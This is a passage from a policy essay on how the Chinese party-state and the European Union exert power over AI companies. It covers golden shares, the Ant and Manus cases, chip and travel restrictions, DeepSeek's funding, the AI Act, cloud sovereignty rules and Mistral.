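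Ten of the 15 firms had no state shareholding. The state held 41.6% of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and excluding Hikvision lowers the average state shareholding to 3.6%. A minority holding can still bring influence. China Mobile, a state company, owned about 12% of the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and had a seat on its board and on the committee that advises on strategy. But China Mobile had promised not to buy more shares without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

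These figures probably understate the state's position. They cover only each group's parent or main company, so they miss small holdings in subsidiaries. Huawei counts as zero, although a trade union committee holds nearly all its shares and Chinese trade unions answer to the Communist Party. The list is also too old to include DeepSeek and the other young labs that now build China's best-known models.

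### Golden shares and party cells

A golden share is a small holding, often about 1%, with special rights such as a veto over investments or the appointment of executives. The Party first proposed golden shares for state media companies in 2013. Since then, a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

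The Party also has cells inside companies. Its constitution requires one in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law obliges firms to let the cell operate. In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A cell in a private firm usually has no such right, and mostly recruits members, holds meetings and passes on policy. It can have more influence if a senior executive runs it. Most large companies have a cell, so having one is weak evidence of Party control. Minutes showing that a cell had changed a decision would be much stronger evidence, but companies don't publish them.

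Founders often have political posts too. Cheng and Lim cite research that found only five founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state. Both the party-state and the firms can use these ties to influence each other. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, used his seat on a national advisory body to ask for laws favourable to driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily.

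### Subsidies, permits and contracts

Beijing sets national goals for AI. Cities compete to meet them because local officials' promotions depend partly on results such as growth and new technology. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan ($69 million) a year for AI research and training. Guizhou, a cool province with plenty of hydropower, used cheap electricity and land to attract data centres from Tencent and Alibaba.

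Cities also relax rules for AI firms. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis, although no national law settled who was liable for accidents. Baidu had more than 400 there by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian. Local officials have to offer attractive terms to a firm that can choose among several cities, but the firm has no such choice when it deals with the central government.

The state is also a large customer of AI firms. Economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that these firms innovated more after winning public security contracts, and argued that access to government surveillance data was a major reason. Cheng and Lim suggest instead that firms innovate because agencies pay them to develop custom products. They cite two contracts that forbid firms to keep government data. Yitu, a facial-recognition company, had to give the railway police the source code of everything it made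 specially for them, return or delete their data and keep no copies. Huawei, which runs a government cloud in Sichuan province, faces a penalty of 30% of the contract's value if it keeps data afterwards.

Two contracts are a small sample, and a ban on copying data doesn't prove that nobody copied it. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that undisclosed sharing is possible. The railway police were also a demanding customer in the contracts they examined. The police got the source code for the custom work they commissioned, while Palantir kept the rights to the software underlying the NHS's platform.

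### Registration and content rules

Chinese regulators have a legal power over the release of AI models that American regulators lack. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has generally had to go through these steps:

1. It tests its training data and its model against a national standard.
2. It files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can test the model itself.
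3. If the Cyberspace Administration accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list and can launch.

An app that only sends requests to a listed model has a simpler local procedure.

The rules require output to reflect "core socialist values" and ban, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for testing this. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses all political questions.

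Officials wrote the rules with some regard for the industry. A draft in April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After objections, the final version required them only to take effective steps to improve it, and exempted models used solely for research or inside a company. By the end of 2024 the regulator had listed 302 services. The system is fairly light for companies, but it tightly restricts users' discussion of subjects like the Tiananmen massacre of 1989.

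### The platform state and its critics

Angela Zhang, a law professor, and Alex Yang, who studies business operations, think the Chinese state works like a technology platform. Uber doesn't own the cars, they point out in Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State*. It creates value by bringing drivers and passengers together. The Chinese state similarly builds an arena in which private firms compete, and its work there has three parts:

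- **Growing markets.** The city of Liuzhou arranged test drives of electric cars, and Beijing gave them special green licence plates.
- **Governing them.** The state gets companies to agree on common standards, which has reduced the cost of parts for humanoid robots.
- **Guarding them.** It restricts foreign competitors and stops valuable technology from leaving.

This usually attracts too many firms. They cut prices, and most fail. More than 400 electric car makers have left the market since 2018, and over 140 companies now make humanoid robots. The industry as a whole gains cheaper parts and faster learning, while individual firms may earn very little. The theory explains why a powerful state would leave these industries in private hands. Officials don't know which design will succeed, and they can find out by letting firms compete. Zhang and Yang add that the approach needs a capable state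 and a huge home market, so few countries could copy it.

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai emphasize command more than accounts of state platform capitalism do, which mainly describe how governments and platforms expand abroad together. In what they call "party-state capitalism", they argue, China's leaders once used the state mainly to promote growth but now put the Party's security and survival first. They argue that the Party has therefore extended its reach into private firms and blurred the line between state and private ownership.

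Subsidies and golden shares fit both accounts, because each can help an industry grow and also make it more obedient. The accounts differ more clearly on what officials will do when growth and political control conflict.

### The Ant Group crackdown

In November 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, raising at least $34 billion. On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Ant and Alibaba, had accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

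The regulators had a financial reason to act. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks and other investors would have borne most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. Draft rules published on the day of Ma's summons would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. But officials had known about Ant's business for years and had already approved the listing, so the speech probably explains why they acted when they did.

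The campaign then spread. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July they opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. After the ban on for-profit tutoring later that month, the American shares of TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about 70% of their value in one day. TAL's status as one of the 15 AI national champions did not protect it.

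Zhang's earlier book, *High Wire*, attributes these swings to how agencies respond to the leadership. Agencies leave a booming industry alone while its success pleases the leaders. Once the leaders signal displeasure, each agency has a reason to show zeal, and their combined actions do more damage than anyone planned.

The government later changed course. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and that July a fine of 7.1 billion yuan largely ended the affair. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with other founders, including DeepSeek's. The crackdown supports the command account, because officials regained authority even though it meant enormous losses for private investors. The reversal suggests that officials thought the campaign had gone too far, or at least that they needed the firms again.

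### Manus and the limits on leaving

As the case of Manus shows, founders who dislike Beijing's rules may find it much harder to leave than developers who dislike Apple's rules, who can write apps for Google's Android instead.

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its parent company started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

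In spring 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to undo its US$2 billion purchase of the AI firm Manus. Beijing cited national security (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). The founders were running Manus independently again by the start of September, but its ownership remained unsettled, and Tencent might become the largest shareholder (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026).

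Meta's purchase of Manus was legally an American company buying a Singaporean one, so Beijing's power over the deal must have come from something other than where the companies were registered. Meta may have worried about its advertising revenue from companies based in China, which provided about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus. Manus's founders also had personal and professional ties to China, and moving the company's legal home did not remove either kind of leverage.

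Beijing has also restricted travel by the people who build AI. Since earlier in 2026, some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official permission to go abroad. New national rules that took effect on 15 September let officials bar citizens from leaving the country if those citizens break technology export rules and endanger China's "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes an analyst who warns that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

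Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. In *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, 黃 (2026) notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it affects every restricted employee's family. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

### Chips that Beijing would not let firms buy

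The United States has limited China's access to Nvidia's chips for years, and in 2026 the Chinese government limited it too. After the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China in exchange for a share of the revenue, Chinese officials held back purchases to protect the country's own chipmakers.

In July, Beijing relented a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy some Nvidia H200 chips if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, less than half of what Chinese firms had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

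The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Washington had licensed up to about 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. A blog post by Mark (2026), *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*, cites an early November Reuters report that 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong while Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips.

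Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics" were changing its market, a phrase that could apply to either the US or the Chinese government.

### DeepSeek: from private lab to national asset

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer. The state didn't choose it as a champion, and few officials seem to have noticed it before its models became famous. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, Liang attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang, and four weeks later he attended one with Xi Jinping.

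Public bodies adopted DeepSeek's models almost immediately. Local governments and hospitals announced that they were using them, and one Shenzhen district said it had 70 "AI civil servants" based on DeepSeek. These public bodies may not have needed to deal with the company, because it publishes its models' weights.

Claims about the military use of DeepSeek's models are hard to interpret. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters reported in October that its own review had found about a dozen military tenders from that year naming DeepSeek. The state arms company Norinco had also advertised a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models.

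These records are good evidence that the Chinese armed forces want DeepSeek's models and that arms companies are building products with them. They do not support the allegation that DeepSeek helped, since a supplier can download the weights without telling the company. A contract with DeepSeek, a payment to it or DeepSeek staff on loan to an army unit would be evidence that it did. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, but it cites no records.

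DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang led the round himself and kept control, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). A national AI fund has a small voting stake. Zhang and Yang think it will help align DeepSeek with Chinese chipmakers.

State money became more prominent in DeepSeek's second funding round. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026) reports that the company favoured government and corporate funds, turned away funds that pool individuals' money and might raise 100 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports a final sum of nearly $16 billion, with some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions taking part. At the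 reported valuation, the new investors together would own at most about a fifth of the company. As with the Trump administration and Intel, the government's influence depends much less on its shares than on its other powers.

Officials have already used some of those powers. DeepSeek needs permission to buy H200s, and some of its staff need permission to travel. Gizmodo reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). This is only a reported suspicion, and no finding against either company has followed.

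### The paradox of control

The Chinese government can force an AI firm to cooperate more easily than the American government can, but it can't force the firm to do brilliant work. The Cairo Review calls this a paradox of control. A lab needs excellent engineers, quick decisions and room to experiment, and heavy control could take away all three, so Beijing prefers to steer AI firms rather than seize them.

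Beijing might exert more control if a lab became indispensable and resisted official guidance, if it moved its computing abroad, or if a war over Taiwan seemed likely. Even then, The Cairo Review expects tighter licences, compulsory state access and forced partnerships before any formal takeover.

Evidence that party-state control is already holding back Chinese AI is hard to find. Chinese AI companies are raising record sums, and Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, counts 381 start-ups worth at least $1 billion. But investment might have been even higher without the restrictions. If Chinese models fell further behind American ones, that wouldn't settle the question either, because American chip controls could be responsible. Comparing people and firms affected by the restrictions with similar ones that are unaffected would provide better evidence.

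| Possible cost | Evidence that would show it | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers leave | More of them go abroad before they are senior enough to need permission | Better pay abroad |
| Founders leave | More start-ups register abroad from the first day | Easier access to American investors and chips |
| Models arrive late | Labs that officials push towards Chinese chips fall behind labs that they leave alone | Differences in skill and money |
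| Private investors withdraw | Their share of funding falls after each intervention | American limits on investing in China |

Bloomberg has suggested that the travel rules may make ambitious researchers decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. If so, the restrictions will keep current top researchers in the country but drive away some who would have joined them later, and that loss won't be visible for years.

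The evidence on chips is more direct. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training failed repeatedly, even with Huawei engineers helping, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late. This is one case, and part of the delay reportedly had other causes, but it is the kind of setback the paradox predicts.

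If the limit of 200,000 H200 chips was less than half of what firms requested, Beijing was refusing more than 200,000. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the refused chips would provide roughly a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. The real loss is probably smaller, because firms may have asked for more chips than they needed and can use some in data centres abroad. Beijing may also think the delay is worth it, since labs that train on Huawei chips are less vulnerable to new American export restrictions.

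## The European Union: governing AI firms based elsewhere

The European Union's power over the leading AI firms comes from setting conditions for selling to its market of about 450 million people. Nearly all of these firms are American or Chinese, so the EU has no hold over them comparable to China's power to stop its AI engineers from going abroad. The EU can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't make a foreign firm supply one or stop a foreign government from cutting off access to one.

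### A large market with few suppliers of its own

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of Europe's cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely moved since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy's chief analyst thinks no local company can match.

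Europe imports over 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States (Blancato 2026, *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*). Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, but it is far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk".

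The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, so the act restricts release less than China's registration system does.

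The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. It has had full powers to investigate and enforce since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

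The AI Act doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't settle a dispute between a European army and its AI supplier like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed, and who wanted the delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

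The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office more power. The office now has sole responsibility for an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. That would include OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities, according to the law firm CMS (2026). These were real problems, because a company can't easily design a product to meet an unfinished standard. But companies and governments had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November, the day before the Commission proposed the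 Omnibus, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The US government had been criticising EU technology rules all year.

The content of the Omnibus suggests that European pressure mattered more than American pressure. The postponed rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties that apply mainly to American developers took effect on time. If Washington had dictated the terms, the duties on American developers would more likely have been postponed and the other rules kept on schedule. American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they benefited too, but the European Parliament and the member governments had their own reasons to vote for the delay.

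### From fines to tariffs

The EU has so far clashed with Washington mostly over two other laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and transparency. Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, lists fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta under the Digital Markets Act, and €120 million for X under the Digital Services Act. He wrote in June 2026 that the second Trump administration had not yet retaliated with trade measures on behalf of technology companies.

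That changed on 23 July, when the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers could tell users about cheaper offers outside its app store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines, according to 冯 (2026) in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*. The next day Trump announced an investigation of the EU under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries that the US government finds are treating American commerce unreasonably. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and promised that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to Superville and Binkley (2026) in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. American lawmakers had asked for such an investigation three days earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU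 tech rules*.

The fine was small for Google, at about 0.3% of Alphabet's annual revenue, when the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10%. Google could also challenge it in the EU's courts, which would keep the dispute between a regulator and a company.

A tariff brings another government into the dispute, and a trade specialist quoted by 冯 points out that it may hurt European exporters with no direct connection to technology. In June, for example, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine because France taxes the revenue of large digital companies. French winemakers gain little from that tax but could lose their American customers over it, so they have a reason to lobby Paris on the same side as Google.

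The threats did not stop the Commission from fining Google, but they may have had more effect on new laws. Blancato attributes the lack of a "Buy European" requirement in the Commission's latest cloud proposal to a wish to avoid American retaliation. Officials can weaken a draft without public confrontation, so counting fines will understate Washington's influence.

### The prosecutor's email

Propp thinks that American sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which is in The Hague but isn't an EU body, did much to convince Europeans that they could no longer rely on American cloud companies. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then the court's prosecutor. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (reproduced in De Martin 2025, *Trump’s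 sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but this doesn't contradict the report that one official lost his account. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services", a phrase that doesn't specify who disconnected him.

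In February 2026 a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, told British MPs that the decision had been the court's, according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in this evidence and asked for a correction. It repeated that it had never suspended its services to the court. Microsoft's public statements therefore don't establish who closed the account.

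American law had the same effect in either version of events. People and companies that provide services to someone under these sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026). Microsoft therefore had a strong reason to stop serving Khan. If the court acted first, it may have done so to protect everyone else's accounts, which would show how much it depended on Microsoft.

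By December 2025 the sanctions covered 11 court officials. The court says it is replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Its evidence will be harder to move, because prosecutors use an evidence-review system from Relativity, a Chicago company, and Microsoft has helped build their wider evidence platform. Khan could replace his email address quickly, but a researcher who studies the prosecutor's use of technology expects that sanctions on the whole court would "bring things to a halt".

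### How Europe interpreted the June suspension

Three days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called the suspension "the materialisation of the 'kill switch'". Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) acknowledges that a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud hosting is unlikely, but argues that the United States now treats the most capable models as strategic assets and makes access to them conditional.

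French political opponents drew the same lesson from the episode. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called for support for Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, described France as a digital colony. A Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty but added that European measures should not discriminate against partners.

The legal scholar Théodore Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington did not aim the order at Europe. He treats the order's focus on foreigners as a by-product of export law, since Americans lost access to the models too.

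Christakis is probably right about the motive, but this only slightly reassures Europeans. A European hospital that used Fable 5 to find weaknesses in its software lost access to the model regardless of what the White House intended. His argument matters more for predicting the next suspension. If the order was an improvised response to a security problem, Europe could reduce the risk of another by negotiating for notice and consultation, whereas a government that wanted to use access as a weapon would have little reason to agree.

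### Who may host public data

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the suspension, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act would create four levels of protection from foreign control, and the most sensitive public data would need the highest level. This table combines Propp's account of the requirements and the Commission's estimates with Blancato's view of who could qualify.

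| Level | What a provider must show | Share of public contracts | Could an American hyperscaler qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU entity hosts the data in the EU, and no foreign law makes the provider report unexploited software weaknesses to a foreign government | About 70% | Probably, through a European subsidiary |
| 2 | Foreign governments can't access the data or switch off the service | About 20% | Possibly, through a venture with a European majority owner |
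| 3 | No foreign country or company controls the provider | Under 10% | Only with an exemption |
| 4 | No foreign country controls its components either | About 1% | No |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). She conceded that American companies would struggle to reach the top levels. One obstacle is the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that lets American prosecutors demand data American companies store abroad.

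The reserved market may be too small to create a European competitor. OVHcloud, a French provider, has estimated that it needs 15% of Europe's public procurement closed to foreign competition. Levels 3 and 4 together cover less than 11% of contracts, and agencies could still choose a foreign provider if there were no adequate alternative. France used a similar argument for years to keep its national health data with Microsoft, and only recently decided to move to a French provider. Member states would also enforce the rules themselves, and Blancato expects hyperscalers could win contracts in the more lenient ones.

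France wants an explicit preference for European suppliers, while Germany favours a more inclusive approach. The Commission's draft has softer measures. Its procurement criteria favour providers who add value within the EU (Tech Policy Press, *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*). It also includes an "open source first" principle for public buyers, according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). Blancato notes that the package encourages open-source software without requiring it. The European Parliament and the member governments have to approve the act and may change it.

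European governments also have some of the powers they worry about the United States having. Propp points out that France, Spain and several other member states can compel companies to produce evidence stored abroad. EU sanctions can also cut off services. In July 2025 they led Microsoft to suspend its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

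### "Sovereign" services from foreign companies

American companies now sell products that promise European customers more control. In a typical sovereign cloud, a European company owns and runs the data centre and an American company licenses the software. The American company can't read the data or switch off the servers directly, but it still writes the updates. If the US government prohibited updates, the cloud might run normally for weeks or months while security flaws accumulated. A government using the cloud would still need to find another supplier, but it would have time to do so.

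Hosting data centres locally gives Europe much less control if foreign companies own them. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he said this had never happened. The French AI and Digital Council warns that data centres on French soil would not stop American services from being cut off, and that their computing power may go mainly to American companies.

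In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for German public bodies that was to run on an SAP subsidiary's cloud, which uses Microsoft technology. The operator is German, but the service depends on OpenAI as well as Microsoft, and an American export order could still stop OpenAI from supplying its models.

The Commission's plans could increase the dependence they are meant to reduce. The proposed cloud act aims to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2035 and would create zones where builders get permits within 12 months. Blancato warns that without a preference for European companies, these zones may strengthen the hyperscalers, which have the most money to build. Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe really have a plan for tech sovereignty* goes further and argues that the package will entrench foreign control of Europe's economy. Whether it does depends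 heavily on who gets the new capacity, for example whether a zone reserves part of its electricity for European cloud companies or serves whoever applies first.

### Chips, gigafactories and Mistral

The EU's other remedy is public money for the chip industry. The first Chips Act mobilised more than €52 billion, but Europe remains far from its target of making 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Blancato puts its share at 8–10% since the 1990s. The proposed Chips Act 2.0 aims to increase both demand for European chips and their supply, with an estimated €120 billion of public and private investment. Blancato expects only a modest increase in manufacturing and more success in designing specialised AI chips.

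In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June, but it missed its target of opening the formal competition by the end of 2025. The fund equals about 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as an H100, they would provide less than a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Newer chips are several times faster, but OpenAI will be buying them as well.

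Gigafactories could still be large enough for one or two good European models if the EU didn't divide their capacity among hundreds of projects. The French council wants governments to reserve part of Europe's public computing power for frontier research. That may be politically difficult, since every country that pays for a site will want its own universities and companies to use it.

Mistral is the obvious candidate to benefit. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch company ASML provided €1.3 billion and became the largest shareholder, with about 11%. Other investors include the French state investment bank Bpifrance and two American companies, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mistral works with the German defence company Helsing on battlefield AI. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement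 that gives the armed forces and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure.

### Would a European champion be safer?

Washington could not order a European supplier such as Mistral to cut off the French army the way it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. It could still withhold the Nvidia chips that Mistral uses, but an embargo would mostly limit future models and extra capacity, because chips already in a French data centre would keep working.

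A domestic firm can also capture its own government. *Technological Sovereignty, Big Tech and the Military-Digital complex* (Crespi, Guarascio and Reljic, 2026) argues that even the United States and China can lose technological sovereignty when their largest companies steer technology towards private goals. Crespi and colleagues judge sovereignty partly by whether a state can align technology companies with its own strategic objectives, so having a national champion doesn't guarantee sovereignty.

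Mistral's history gives some support to this concern. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, while Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it. Supporters of a softer law argued that strict rules would prevent Europe from competing with American firms. In February 2024, weeks after member governments had approved the act's final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. France had a stake in Mistral's success and was less free to regulate it, though none of this shows that Mistral controlled French policy.

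Procurement rules could make the dependence worse, because barring a good second supplier gives the protected firm more bargaining power. A government that excludes foreign suppliers therefore needs at least two European ones, or the right and ability to run the protected firm's models without the firm's help.

Mistral makes the second option easier than most American firms do, because it publishes the weights of many of its models. An army with its own servers and skilled staff could keep using those models after a dispute, but it would lose some of this protection if it came to rely on models whose weights Mistral doesn't publish.

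### The case for buying foreign technology

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that Europeans confuse sovereignty with "techno-politicization", or choosing technology for political instead of operational reasons. According to Fried, Karp thinks excluding foreign suppliers may create an illusion of sovereignty while making armed forces less effective. Karp has an interest in this conclusion because he sells software to European governments, but his argument is strong in some cases. Ukraine would have fought much less effectively without Starlink, and a rule against foreign satellite links in 2022 would have helped Russia.

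But an army needs its system to be available as well as good. Suppose a foreign system is worth 100 to an army when it works and a domestic one is worth 80, and that the foreign system has a probability p of being cut off when the army needs it. If the army has no fallback, the foreign system's expected value is

100 × (1 − p),

so the domestic system is better if p is above 20%. If the army keeps a fallback worth 50, the expected value is

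100 × (1 − p) + 50 × p,

and the foreign system remains the better choice until p reaches 40%, before counting the cost of the fallback. These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a tested fallback can make it reasonable to buy the better foreign product. Karp's argument assumes that p is low. Ukraine's loss of drone links in October 2026 suggests that it isn't negligible, even for a country at war whose supplier's government is helping it.

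Milward made the related economic argument to British MPs that the United States has little reason to cut off allies who buy one of its greatest exports. The committee's chair replied that Washington had been threatening to invade Greenland. Milward also argued that countries have often gained more from adopting a technology quickly than from inventing it. That may well be true of most offices and factories, where losing the best model for a few weeks would be an inconvenience.

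Christakis also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting American models for cyber defence, because European hospitals and banks need a head start on attackers as much as American ones do. Some Europeans responded to the June suspension by saying that Europe was better off without the models. A hospital that refused to use them would always lack the protection that it lost for 18 days in June.
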